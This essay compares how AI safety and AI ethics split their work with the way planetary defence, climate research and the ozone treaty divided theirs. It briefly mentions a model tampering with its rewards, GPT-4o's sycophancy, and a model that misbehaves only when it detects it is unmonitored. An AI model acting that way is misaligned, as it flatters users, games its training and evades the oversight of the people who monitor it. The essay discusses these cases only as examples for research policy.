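Sagan and Ostro probably overestimated the danger from today's methods. A country with nuclear missiles has little use for a weapon that takes years to arrive and that every observatory can watch. Aiming an asteroid at a particular country is also much harder than making it miss the Earth, because an attacker needs to control its path far more precisely. Before DART, nobody could predict precisely how much extra push Dimorphos would get from the debris flying off it. Better methods could make aiming easier, but waiting, as Sagan and Ostro advised, is also risky, since a country that starts work only after finding an asteroid may have too little time.

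Nuclear devices raise a more immediate problem. For a large asteroid, or one that astronomers find late, a nuclear explosion may be the only thing powerful enough. But the 1963 test ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions in space, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons there. Neither makes an exception for asteroids. The *TTX5 reference sheet*, used in an American planetary defence exercise, lists a nuclear device among the options but warns that treaties restrict it and nobody has tried it on an asteroid. The UN Security Council might authorise its use in an emergency, but any of the five permanent members could veto that.

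Ordinary missions raise legal questions too. If a spacecraft pushes an asteroid only half as far as planned, the asteroid could hit a country that was never in danger. Lawyers who advise the mission planners have been preparing a report on who must act, which methods are legal and who pays for damage. Funding for their coordinator ran out in August 2024, and in February 2025 they were looking for more, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). A coordinator costs far less than a $1.6 billion telescope, so lack of money alone can't explain the gap. Campbell's account of work at the edge of a discipline seems to fit better, since space agencies may not think of this legal work as their own.

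Nobody has clear authority to approve a deflection either, so even in a field that works this well, the law is less developed than the engineering. An association of astronauts once proposed three international groups, one to give warnings, one to plan missions and one to authorise them. The first two exist, but the planning group only coordinates, as the Secure World Foundation's *Leading on Global Planetary Defense Efforts* explains, and individual countries would have to carry out any mission.

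### When do separate fields work well?

Asteroid researchers and climate researchers can mostly ignore each other for reasons that may not apply to other fields. Separate fields work well if their problems have different causes, neither field's remedies make the other's problem worse, some organisation covers what both leave out, and they don't depend on the same small budget.

Gravity determines the paths of asteroids, while the climate is warming mainly because people burn fossil fuels, so understanding one problem explains almost nothing about the other. In AI, the same fault can concern both safety and ethics, as with the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update or the errors a diagnostic system makes with new kinds of patients. Separate teams may then look for the same cause twice, or each fix only part of the fault. But some of the problems the two fields study are unrelated. Low pay for the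 workers who label training data has little to do with how a model comes to tamper with its rewards, and there is no obvious reason for the same people to study both.

Planetary defence also differs from AI safety in that nobody makes asteroids. An astronomer who ignores the climate has not helped to warm it, but a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic helps to build a product that may treat some of its users unfairly. The researcher could still reasonably leave bias to a colleague, but the company couldn't do the same, because it is responsible for the whole product.

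Remedies are also easier to keep separate in planetary defence than in AI. Deflecting an asteroid has no noticeable effect on the climate, and cutting emissions does not make an asteroid impact more likely. Planetary defence could harm arms control, though, as Sagan and Ostro's warning shows, so experts in those two fields do need to talk. AI safety and AI ethics are more like planetary defence and arms control than planetary defence and climate policy. In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English, because the methods wrongly taught the models to avoid words that minorities use. Remedies from AI ethics can also harm safety. AI ethicists often want companies to publish more about their models so that outsiders can check them, but the same details may help someone get around a safeguard. Either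 remedy may still be right, but somebody from the other field should look at it before a company adopts it.

Specialisation depends on someone else covering the remaining problems, and AI meets that condition unevenly. An asteroid researcher can leave the climate to thousands of scientists, national weather services and a UN panel that has reported on it since 1990. In AI, regulators in many countries cover discrimination, but they mostly act after a system is in use. The British and American institutes and the *International AI Safety Report* have narrowed their scope, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI is still young. Handing over a problem also takes some trust. The astronomers who passed on the warning about 2024 YR4 were not in conflict with the mission planners, but Bristow and colleagues think the perceived conflict between AI ethics and AI safety affects how far people who develop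 and govern AI can trust each other and work together.

Funding complicates the comparison, because NASA pays for both asteroid searches and climate satellites from its science account. For 2026 the White House proposed $304.2 million for planetary defence, slightly more than the earlier figure of $296.7 million in NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). It also proposed cutting NASA's Earth data system from $311.5 million to $114.6 million. Anyone who saw only those two budget lines might think planetary defence was taking money from climate research.

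NASA's budget totals suggest that climate research depended much more on the size of the whole science account than on how much of it went to asteroids. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, the White House asked for $3.9 billion for NASA's science and Congress enacted $7.25 billion, including $300 million for NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids. The difference is about eleven times the telescope's share, so cancelling the telescope would have replaced only a small part of what the White House wanted to cut. But $300 million is not trivial, and the two fields would have to compete for money if the account shrank far enough.

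AI safety and AI ethics mostly have different funders, and there is little evidence that ethics organisations have lost grants because of warnings about extinction. Time may be scarcer than money, both in legislatures and at AI companies. A company may leave only a few days between finishing a model and releasing it. If testers can run only some of their checks in that time, adding a test for dangerous abilities may mean dropping one for bias, however much money either field has.

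## What does climate research show about dividing a problem?

Climate research shows that separate groups can study one problem well if they work from the same assumptions and someone regularly combines their results. But some subjects stayed neglected for years even though a group was officially responsible for them. Experts in one field have also taken on another field's problem. The treaty that protects the ozone layer led companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with chemicals that warm the climate, and the treaty's members later agreed to cut those chemicals too.

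### Do climate researchers avoid this quarrel?

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022) presents climate research as a healthier model for AI. She points out that climate researchers who study the present effects of warming don't usually condemn those who study its long-term effects. People who model the worst cases don't dismiss heatwave research as a waste of time either.

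Grunewald, who looked at what happened to AI ethics after the warnings of 2023, doubts that environmentalists get along so well. He thinks that hardly anyone cares only about present environmental damage, and that the few people who do complain that climate change gets all the attention.

Some conservation biologists have made that complaint. In 2016 Sean Maxwell and three colleagues reviewed the recorded threats to 8,688 species that were in danger of extinction or close to being so. Hunting, fishing and logging harmed 72% of them, farming harmed 62%, and climate change harmed 19%. Writing in *Nature*, they warned that efforts on climate change should not overshadow these older and more immediate threats. Their warning is much like the distraction argument about AI.

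Grunewald suggests there should perhaps be more such complaints. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and much of it comes from the same fuels that warm the planet. But he doesn't claim that concern about climate change has distracted people from dirty air. Rich countries had mostly dealt with their worst air pollution before they began to worry about the climate, and poor countries have worried about air pollution throughout.

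Climate researchers also agree about the basic danger far more than AI researchers do. Nearly all accept that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, and they argue about how much and with what effects. Someone who studies heatwaves and someone who studies the collapse of ice sheets use the same temperature records and much the same physics, so each has good reason to take the other's work seriously. Many AI ethicists, by contrast, think the danger that AI safety researchers study is close to imaginary. Being more courteous wouldn't remove that disagreement, so Piper's comparison offers AI researchers a goal without showing them how to reach it.

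### How the IPCC divides the work

Every six years or so, volunteer scientists assess published research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member countries that does no research of its own. *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* (2025) describes the IPCC's three working groups. The last column of this table shows what each could tell a coastal city worried about floods.

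| Working group | Subject | What it could tell the city |
|---|---|---|
| I | The physical science of climate change | How far and how fast the sea may rise |
| II | Impacts, adaptation and vulnerability | Who would be flooded, and whether sea walls would protect them |
| III | Mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions | What it would take to slow the rise |

No one could do all of this alone. Working Group II's 2022 report had 270 authors from 67 countries and drew on more than 34,000 papers and reports.

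The three groups can combine their findings more easily because they share scenarios. Researchers outside the IPCC have written five stories about how the world might develop this century, with different assumptions about population, income, education and cooperation between countries. They combine each story with different levels of greenhouse gases. In the scenario SSP2-4.5, for example, "SSP2" is the story in which the world carries on roughly as it has, and "4.5" is the extra heat the gases trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. Physicists use the scenario's emissions to project temperatures. Other researchers combine those temperatures with the scenario's population and income to estimate who suffers, and economists work out which energy sources and policies would produce such emissions. If each group imagined its own future, nobody could compare the cost of a sea wall with the cost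 of cutting emissions.

The IPCC also has several ways to deal with subjects that cross its divisions. Working Group II's 2022 report had seven "cross-chapter papers", including one on coastal cities, which combined material from chapters on water, health and towns. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) explains that some special reports cover subjects that concern two or all three working groups, such as a 2012 report on extreme weather. At the end of each cycle, a synthesis report combines the findings of all three groups.

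AI safety and AI ethics have no real equivalent of climate research's shared scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research much as the IPCC does, but researchers who study biased hiring and researchers who study loss of control rarely start from the same description of what AI systems will be doing in 2035 and who will be using them. A shared description would be useful even if they disagreed about how likely it was.

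Shared scenarios can also spread a mistake. Many researchers used a very high-emission scenario called RCP8.5, later updated as SSP5-8.5, to represent a world without climate policy. It now looks implausible, partly because renewable energy has become cheap. Studies of crops, coral reefs and coastlines that used it share this weakness, even if they were otherwise careful. Modellers preparing scenarios for the IPCC's seventh assessment have replaced it with a lower one at the top of the range.

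The seventh assessment, which the IPCC plans to finish in 2029, keeps the three working groups. All three are contributing to its only special report, which is on cities and due in 2027. Working Group II will also update the IPCC's 1994 technical guidelines on adaptation and include ways to measure whether adaptation is working. According to *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact*, IPCC authors face a rapidly growing literature on some subjects and very little published data on others. Better coordination can help with the first problem but not the second, because the IPCC can only assess research that exists.

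### Why people avoided talking about adaptation

Since its 2001 report, the IPCC has had one working group for adaptation and another for mitigation. Yet for years many people who worked on climate policy were reluctant to discuss adaptation, because they feared it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, Al Gore called adaptation "a kind of laziness".

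Roger Pielke and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2007 that this taboo had done harm. Some warming was already unavoidable, and even rapid cuts in emissions would take decades to make much difference to the weather. People are also vulnerable for reasons that have nothing to do with the climate. In parts of the Philippines, officials who thought of floods only as a climate problem could miss the main cause. The sea was rising by one to three millimetres a year, but the land was sinking by several centimetres a year or more because people were pumping out so much groundwater.

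The fear behind the taboo was understandable, since people who believe that sea walls will protect them may see less reason to give up coal. Amanda Carrico and colleagues tested this in 2015 by giving Americans information about adaptation, and found no sign that it made them less willing to support cuts in emissions. Like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, though, this one can't show how governments divide their time and money.

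People now discuss adaptation freely, but funding is still far short of what is needed. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that developing countries would need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received about $26 billion in public money from abroad. The old taboo on discussing adaptation probably explains little of this gap. A rich country benefits when it pays for emissions cuts abroad, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a sea wall in Bangladesh mostly protects Bangladeshis.

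A working group on adaptation thus gave the subject an official place and hundreds of experts, but it didn't make politicians want to hear about it. The same could happen if an institution made a team officially responsible for a neglected AI problem.

### How much warming do researchers study?

Other critics say that climate researchers have paid too little attention to high levels of warming. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, searched the IPCC's fifth assessment and the special reports published up to 2020 for every temperature written in the form "3 °C". They compared how often each temperature appeared with how likely that much warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million (ppm), a level that many scenarios without strong climate policy pass by 2100, they found a large mismatch:

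| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C. One likely reason is that governments adopted 1.5 °C as an aspiration in the 2015 Paris Agreement and then asked the IPCC for a special report on it. Jehn and colleagues also suggest that the IPCC's need for consensus makes its reports conservative, and that scientists may be reluctant to discuss the worst cases because well-funded campaigns have accused them of alarmism.

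The mismatch depends on the concentration, though. The policies and plans that governments had announced at the time pointed to about 550 ppm. Jehn and colleagues report that the pattern of mentions roughly matched the probabilities at that level when the special report on 1.5 °C was excluded. They still describe the gap as fairly insensitive to the concentration, which seems too strong.

Counting temperatures is also a crude way to measure research. When the team checked mentions between 5 and 10 °C, many had nothing to do with future global warming. Two of the three mentions of 8 °C in one report were about local warming in the Arctic and the temperature salmon prefer. The reports therefore cover very high warming even less than the few mentions suggest. At the low end, a sentence that only states the Paris goal counts as much as one that reports a finding.

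In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues later counted the temperatures mentioned in all six assessments. The first four gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2 °C, but only 14% of the temperatures in the sixth were above 2 °C. Working Group I, whose researchers project warming, paid more attention to high temperatures than the other two groups, including the one that studies what warming would do to people. The synthesis reports usually had the best balance between high and low temperatures.

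In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) went further and called for research on how climate change might cause societies to collapse or even humans to go extinct. They cited a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% had a section on extreme effects or on wider crises such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's 14 special reports had dealt with catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues proposed one, which would have expanded an existing proposal for a report on tipping points, the thresholds past which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet becomes hard to stop. Governments chose to have a special report on cities instead, though the next report from the IPCC's Working Group I will have a chapter on tipping points and other unlikely but severe changes.

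*Climate Endgame* came out nine days before Piper's article, and the argument that followed was much like the one about AI. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers already gave catastrophe plenty of attention. RCP8.5 and its successor made up about half of the scenario mentions in Working Group II's recent reports, although few experts still thought them plausible. They warned that more emphasis on catastrophe could crowd out work on more likely futures. They added that fear of overpopulation had once helped justify forced sterilisation, and that fear of climate change might be harming young people's mental health.

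Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that studying a high-emission scenario is different from studying catastrophe. A researcher can use RCP8.5 to estimate how much less wheat a country will grow without asking whether hunger would start a war. They also pointed out that a disaster could begin at any of five stages, from emissions to the way people respond. If each stage independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would still be about 5%. The 99% is only an illustration. With 99.9%, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

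In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) agreed that someone should study extreme climate risks, but feared that this research could make climate change look unsolvable and so discourage people from acting. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp and colleagues denied that studying extreme risks conflicts with democratic action on the climate.

The two sides' counts are compatible. A report can use an extreme scenario for its studies of crops and coral and still mention 1.5 °C far more often than any other temperature. If reports do both, researchers may have neglected the middle of the range, where the world is probably heading. In an online discussion of Jehn and colleagues' count, one of the team said that the gap in research was mostly between 2 and 3.5 °C. Burgess and colleagues treat SSP2-4.5 as a plausible high-emission future, and the IPCC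 puts the likely warming under that scenario at 2.1 to 3.5 °C. So the two sides began by disagreeing about catastrophe but ended up wanting more research on nearly the same temperatures.

The climate researchers could make this much progress because they were arguing about the same reports and scenarios, and each side could check the other's count. They also agreed from the start that catastrophe deserved study. AI ethicists and AI safety researchers have less common ground, but they could at least tally which future systems and harms each field's papers assume.

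### Research on people and policies

Physical scientists can calculate how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the climate, but they can't say why a town rejects a wind farm or which taxes voters will accept. Indra Overland and Benjamin Sovacool (2020) used records of 4.3 million research grants, worth $1.3 trillion and from 333 funders, to examine how much funding such questions receive. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received nearly nine times as much money for climate research as the social sciences (770% more). Social science about reducing climate change received only 0.12% of the money for research on all subjects, including those unrelated to climate.

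Funding is a poor measure of attention because satellites, ships and supercomputers cost far more than interviews. A fair division of effort could still leave natural scientists with most of the budget. But equipment probably doesn't explain the whole difference in funding, and many of the remaining obstacles to cutting emissions are political and social.

The economist Richard Tol (2022), in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, found a related gap in the IPCC's work. When the IPCC began in 1988, hardly any climate policies existed, so it assessed what ideal policies might achieve. Governments have since introduced many policies, and researchers have studied how they turned out. Tol argues that the IPCC's sixth assessment largely left out this research. He thinks the IPCC is too close to policymakers to criticise their mistakes, and suggests that countries' research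 and education authorities should control the IPCC instead.

Tol exaggerates somewhat, since Working Group III's 2022 report did estimate that existing policies were avoiding at least 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year. His explanation is still worth taking seriously, because government representatives approve each report's summary line by line, and few of them want to read that their own policy failed. The governments that fund national AI institutes could be just as reluctant to have those institutes study whether their AI policies work.

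### How the ozone treaty took on a climate problem

In the 1980s, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and they later agreed to end it. Manufacturers turned instead to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine, but which trap heat.

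Scientists already knew in the 1980s that refrigerants contributed to global warming. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, people felt that the warming effect of HFCs, which replaced CFCs, was "low enough" and that ending the damage to the ozone layer was more urgent. This was a sensible choice at the time. Over a century, a kilogram of the CFC used in car air conditioners warms the climate as much as 10,200 kg of carbon dioxide. The figure for its replacement, HFC-134a, is about an eighth of that, at 1,300 kg, although other estimates go as high as 1,500 kg. By getting rid of CFCs, the Montreal Protocol delayed climate change by an estimated 7 to 12 years.

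But 1,300 kg is still a lot. If the half-kilogram of HFC-134a in a car's air conditioner leaks out, it warms the climate roughly as much as driving the car 4,000 km. People also kept buying more air conditioners. *Updated Global Warming Potentials and Radiative Efficiencies of Halocarbons* reports that HFC-134a went from very rare to the fourth most abundant gas of its kind in the atmosphere in about 20 years. If the world eventually used eight times as much HFC-134a as the CFC it replaced, the whole climate benefit would disappear.

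NOAA (2022), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, credits Mack McFarland with being the first to describe the importance of future HFC emissions. McFarland was an atmospheric scientist at the chemical company DuPont who had worked on both the ozone assessments and the IPCC's. In 2009 he and four colleagues projected that uncontrolled HFC emissions in 2050 could cause 9% to 19% as much warming as that year's carbon dioxide emissions. DuPont stood to gain from new rules because it was developing new refrigerants, but the projection didn't depend on that. Like the specialists Donald Campbell wanted, McFarland knew enough about two neighbouring subjects, ozone and climate, to see a problem that fell between them.

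The climate treaty already covered HFCs through the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the protocol set emission limits only for developed countries, and demand was growing fastest elsewhere. It also counted HFCs together with carbon dioxide and other gases, so a country could meet its target without cutting its HFC emissions. *Repurposing of F-gases* mentions the common criticisms that Kyoto covered too short a period and focused mainly on developed countries.

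The ozone treaty was much better equipped. It had binding limits for every country and a fund that helped poorer countries pay for new equipment. It controlled the amount of each chemical that companies made and sold, which is easier to check than the amount that leaks from hundreds of millions of air conditioners. Its technical experts also knew the refrigeration industry well, having already helped it replace one set of chemicals.

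The two groups of experts had begun cooperating before anyone proposed changing the treaty. In 2005 the IPCC and the ozone treaty's technology panel published a joint report on how to protect the ozone layer without adding to global warming. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius, island countries threatened by rising seas, proposed that the ozone treaty should limit HFCs. India and China objected at first that HFCs don't harm ozone and so belonged under the climate treaty. They also had large industries that would need expensive substitutes, so the dispute over which treaty was responsible was partly about who would pay.

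In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, finally agreed to cut their use of HFCs. The Kigali Amendment requires cuts of 85% by 2036 in developed countries and 80% by 2045 in most developing countries. India and some other hot countries have until 2047. NOAA estimates that compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Most of that benefit would come after 2050, since IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an institute that campaigns for such measures, estimates only 0.1 °C by then. But even 0.3 °C is a lot for one group of chemicals.

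NOAA's estimate leaves out HFC-23, which factories produce as an unwanted by-product when making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A kilogram of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 12,690 kg of carbon dioxide. China and India, the main producers, reported measures that should have eliminated most of their emissions by 2017, but *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* used air measurements to show that global emissions had risen.

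An earlier attempt to deal with HFC-23 shows what can go wrong when one field designs a remedy without considering the other's problem. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying it, so a factory could profit by making more HCFC-22, which damages the ozone layer, just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. Climate policy was paying companies to make a chemical that countries had agreed to phase out under the ozone treaty, until the European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

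The ozone experts never took responsibility for the climate as a whole. They left coal, cars and cattle to others and dealt with one family of chemicals, HFCs, because their own treaty had created much of the demand for them and they already had the means to control them. Neither reason would have been enough by itself. If HFCs had come from cattle, the treaty's members would have had no special duty to deal with them and would not have known how. If the treaty had been unable to limit what factories made, its members could have done little about the problem, even though they had helped cause it.

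Countries in the ozone treaty now have to finish phasing out HCFCs, the gases that first replaced many CFCs, while also cutting HFCs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that this extra work requires enough money, affordable alternatives, reliable monitoring and institutions that can handle a growing workload.

The refrigerant that has replaced HFC-134a in most new cars has almost no effect on the climate, but it breaks down in the air into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into rivers and lakes, where it lasts for a very long time. The acid does not affect the ozone layer, but the ozone treaty's scientists assessed it because they had learned to check replacements for other harms. In 2022 they concluded that it was unlikely to do harm in the next few decades, and recommended checking again regularly.

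## Should a field be expected to cover another field's problems?

A researcher who studies one danger from AI has no duty to work on all the others. But someone has to deal with the rest, and specialising doesn't excuse researchers who make another field's problem worse or claim to have covered it when they haven't. Duties also differ between individual researchers, whole fields, and the funders and governments that can see several fields.

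### Why specialists may leave problems to others

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks specialisation is fine and that nobody has a duty to address everything. His view is hard to dispute when applied to individuals. The world contains far more harm than anyone has time to prevent, and a doctor who spends her career on malaria hasn't wronged people with arthritis. Philosophers call helping others an imperfect duty, meaning that everyone should do something but may choose whom to help and how.

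This freedom applies to the choice of subject, but not to everything a specialist does afterwards. Some malaria drugs can damage hearing, and a doctor who prescribes one can't ignore that risk just because hearing is another doctor's specialty. The argument also works less well for a whole profession. If every doctor chose to specialise in malaria, people with arthritis would have no doctor, even though no individual doctor would have done anything wrong.

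The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives another reason for caution in "Epistemic Trespassing" (2019), which is about experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, on evidence that most medical researchers thought poor. Trespassers tend to be overconfident because they know too little about the new subject to notice their mistakes. For example, a safety researcher who works on fairness for a month might implement the four-fifths rule and believe that this solves the problem.

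Ballantyne also points out that some questions need evidence from several fields. Whether a chatbot harms people in distress is one of them. Specialists can't fully answer such a question without trespassing on other fields, but they can work with people who know the other parts, or be less sure of their answers. Physics was needed to properly answer the question on which physicists challenged the WHO in 2020, even though some doctors may have seen them as trespassers.

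Trespassing, or judging questions outside one's expertise, is also a problem for people who rank the dangers of AI, because anyone who says that bias matters less than extinction, or the reverse, is judging both subjects.

### The political cost of breadth

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but between interviews she posts constantly about zoning reform. People begin to doubt that the threat is real, since she has time for zoning, and come to see the asteroid as one more political cause.

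The post acknowledges that AI safety is political, since it involves asking governments to license models, control computing power and sign treaties. But the post argues that safety researchers should stay out of all other politics, which it calls "hobby politics", because each opinion on housing or the Middle East makes the whole movement less credible to people who disagree. It recommends that safety organisations be non-partisan, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement look for allies on both the left and the right.

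One could extend the post into an argument against AI ethics, but it isn't one itself, because none of its examples of hobby politics is about AI. In the comments, the author contrasts AI that might end the world with AI that makes "nasty deepfakes", and says that people who worry mainly about the second have a fundamentally different focus. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction two years earlier. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him as saying that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and should have different names. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisers told Albergotti of a worry that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI".

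That worry now looks reasonable. In 2024 the American AI Safety Institute's remit included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills. When the American and British institutes narrowed their remits in 2025, they kept security and left out bias, so a broad remit may be riskier for AI ethics than for AI safety. It is hard to know whether a narrower American institute would have kept its name, because the Trump administration opposed most regulation anyway.

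The post's main evidence is the history of climate change, which it argues became a left-wing cause partly because campaigners took up so many others. It doesn't show that campaigners would have kept conservative support by avoiding those other causes. It also offers another explanation: carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened industries that then spent decades and billions making climate change a partisan issue. AI safety faces similar opposition. According to Texas Public Radio, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman founded Leading the Future, which pays for campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. The group would have reason to oppose safety rules even if safety researchers never took up other causes.

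Other people think AI safety is already too narrow. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. It describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that drew at most a couple of hundred people, although there is plenty of anger at AI companies in the city. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for an alliance because a handful of companies drive the development of dangerous AI, and people concerned about other harms from AI also want to limit those companies' power.

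These arguments about campaigning don't settle what researchers should study. Two groups can support the same bill without studying each other's subjects. A campaign may have good tactical reasons to talk about only one issue, but a research field that kept quiet about a biased model to please politicians would be failing at its job.

### One problem or two?

The main argument on the other side is that AI safety and AI ethics study different parts of one problem. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House's science office, made this argument in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 *Science* editorial. They argued that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because the harm a system does also depends on who builds it, who uses it and under what rules. Even if a model reliably did what its developer wanted, someone would still have to decide whose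 values it should follow, and they didn't think any group of experts should decide that alone.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe reached a similar view in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020) by comparing the cleaning-robot research agenda with failures of real systems. The agenda's vocabulary described some of what had gone wrong, but a fuller account had to include the people and organisations around the machine. Dobbe has also drawn on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, not of any one component.

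In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and both Uber and the state had supervised the tests badly. An engineer who fixed the software would have fixed only one of these faults.

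Some safety researchers agree. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger says that technical researchers should do much more to support governance, and that people in AI ethics have a lot of relevant expertise.

People who study the same system need not all study every problem with it. Fire and infection can both kill patients in a hospital, but nobody expects the fire officer to study bacteria. The fire officer and the infection nurse do need to talk when one wants doors kept shut and the other wants air to move through the ward. Similarly, AI safety and AI ethics researchers need each other where their remedies affect the same part of a system, and much less elsewhere.

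### What a broader definition would change

Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in "What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" (2025). They would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes much of AI ethics, such as work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They think this shows what the two kinds of work have in common, and that people should judge each project on its merits, whichever field it belongs to. Bristow and colleagues give another reason not to use "safety" narrowly. Using the word to refer only to extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

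But redefining AI safety to include all the papers in Roytburg and Miller's count would more than double the field's size without producing any new research. It could even hide a gap, because a minister who heard that thousands of papers dealt with AI safety might not ask how many were about losing control of AI, or about biased hiring.

The definition of AI safety matters more when funding depends on it. Suppose a fund can pay for ten of the 40 safety proposals it receives. If a broader definition brings in another 40 proposals from AI ethics but no more money, the average chance of a grant falls from 25% to 12.5%. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the best ten of the 80 should win. But reviewers who think loss of control is likely will rank the proposals very differently from reviewers who think it practically impossible, so the result would depend heavily on who sat on the panel.

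In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) defends a broad definition on more practical grounds. She and Gyevnár reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. She thinks the public idea of AI safety is narrower than the research. She argues that if lawmakers focused on failures people can already observe, they wouldn't have to decide whether superintelligence was coming. Ethicists and security experts would also find it easier to work with safety researchers who recognised their expertise.

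Her sample leaves out the forum posts and preprints where much of the work on extinction appears, so the field may be closer to its public image than she suggests. Rules based on observed failures also work best when serious failures resemble earlier, smaller ones. A model that behaves badly only when it detects that it isn't being monitored might not show any smaller failures first. Kasirzadeh does want researchers to keep watching for unlikely catastrophes, but that would be difficult under a law that requires measurements before action.

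### What cybersecurity leaves out

Kasirzadeh wants AI safety to learn from older safety fields, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity. These fields build in backups, monitor systems continuously and change their rules as evidence comes in. But older fields can also have serious gaps. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that cybersecurity has no culture of modelling catastrophic failure.

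They think economic incentives have kept losses from everyday attacks manageable, but that markets price rare disasters and harm to outsiders badly. Suppose everyday attacks cost a company $1 million a year, and it also faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure that would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $10 billion. The expected cost of the rare failure is $100,000 a year to the company but $10 million a year to other people. The company will sensibly spend its security budget on everyday attacks, although the rare failure's expected cost to society is about ten times as high.

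Insurance doesn't fully protect against large cyber-attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lloyd's, the insurance market, doesn't cover severe state-backed attacks and has warned that losses from cyber-attacks could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. About five years ago, Narayanan taught undergraduates at Princeton that one failure could set off others and bring down almost the whole internet for a long time. He apologised for putting original research in a basic course, but felt he had no choice because his field had neglected the subject.

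The complaint about security researchers is slightly too sweeping. In 2023 Lloyd's and a research centre at Cambridge published a model of an attack on payment systems that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. But insurers and a business school did that work, which partly supports the complaint.

Narayanan and Kapoor want security researchers to study catastrophes, even though they reject the usual arguments about existential risk from AI, so people can make this demand without believing in superintelligence. Their demand is also more reasonable than asking AI safety researchers to study discrimination, because security researchers would be using skills they already have to study the worst failures of systems they already protect.

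### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take a position between separate fields and a single one. They describe four ways in which people deal with the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics:

| Mode | What people do | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Exposes hidden assumptions and shows who has power | Personal attacks, which put off newcomers and people with mixed views |
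| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality | Less friction for a while | Caricatures of both sides survive |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences and committees but keep to separate agendas | Both sides stay visible and can form a coalition | Shared problems drop out, and each side reinvents the other's ideas |
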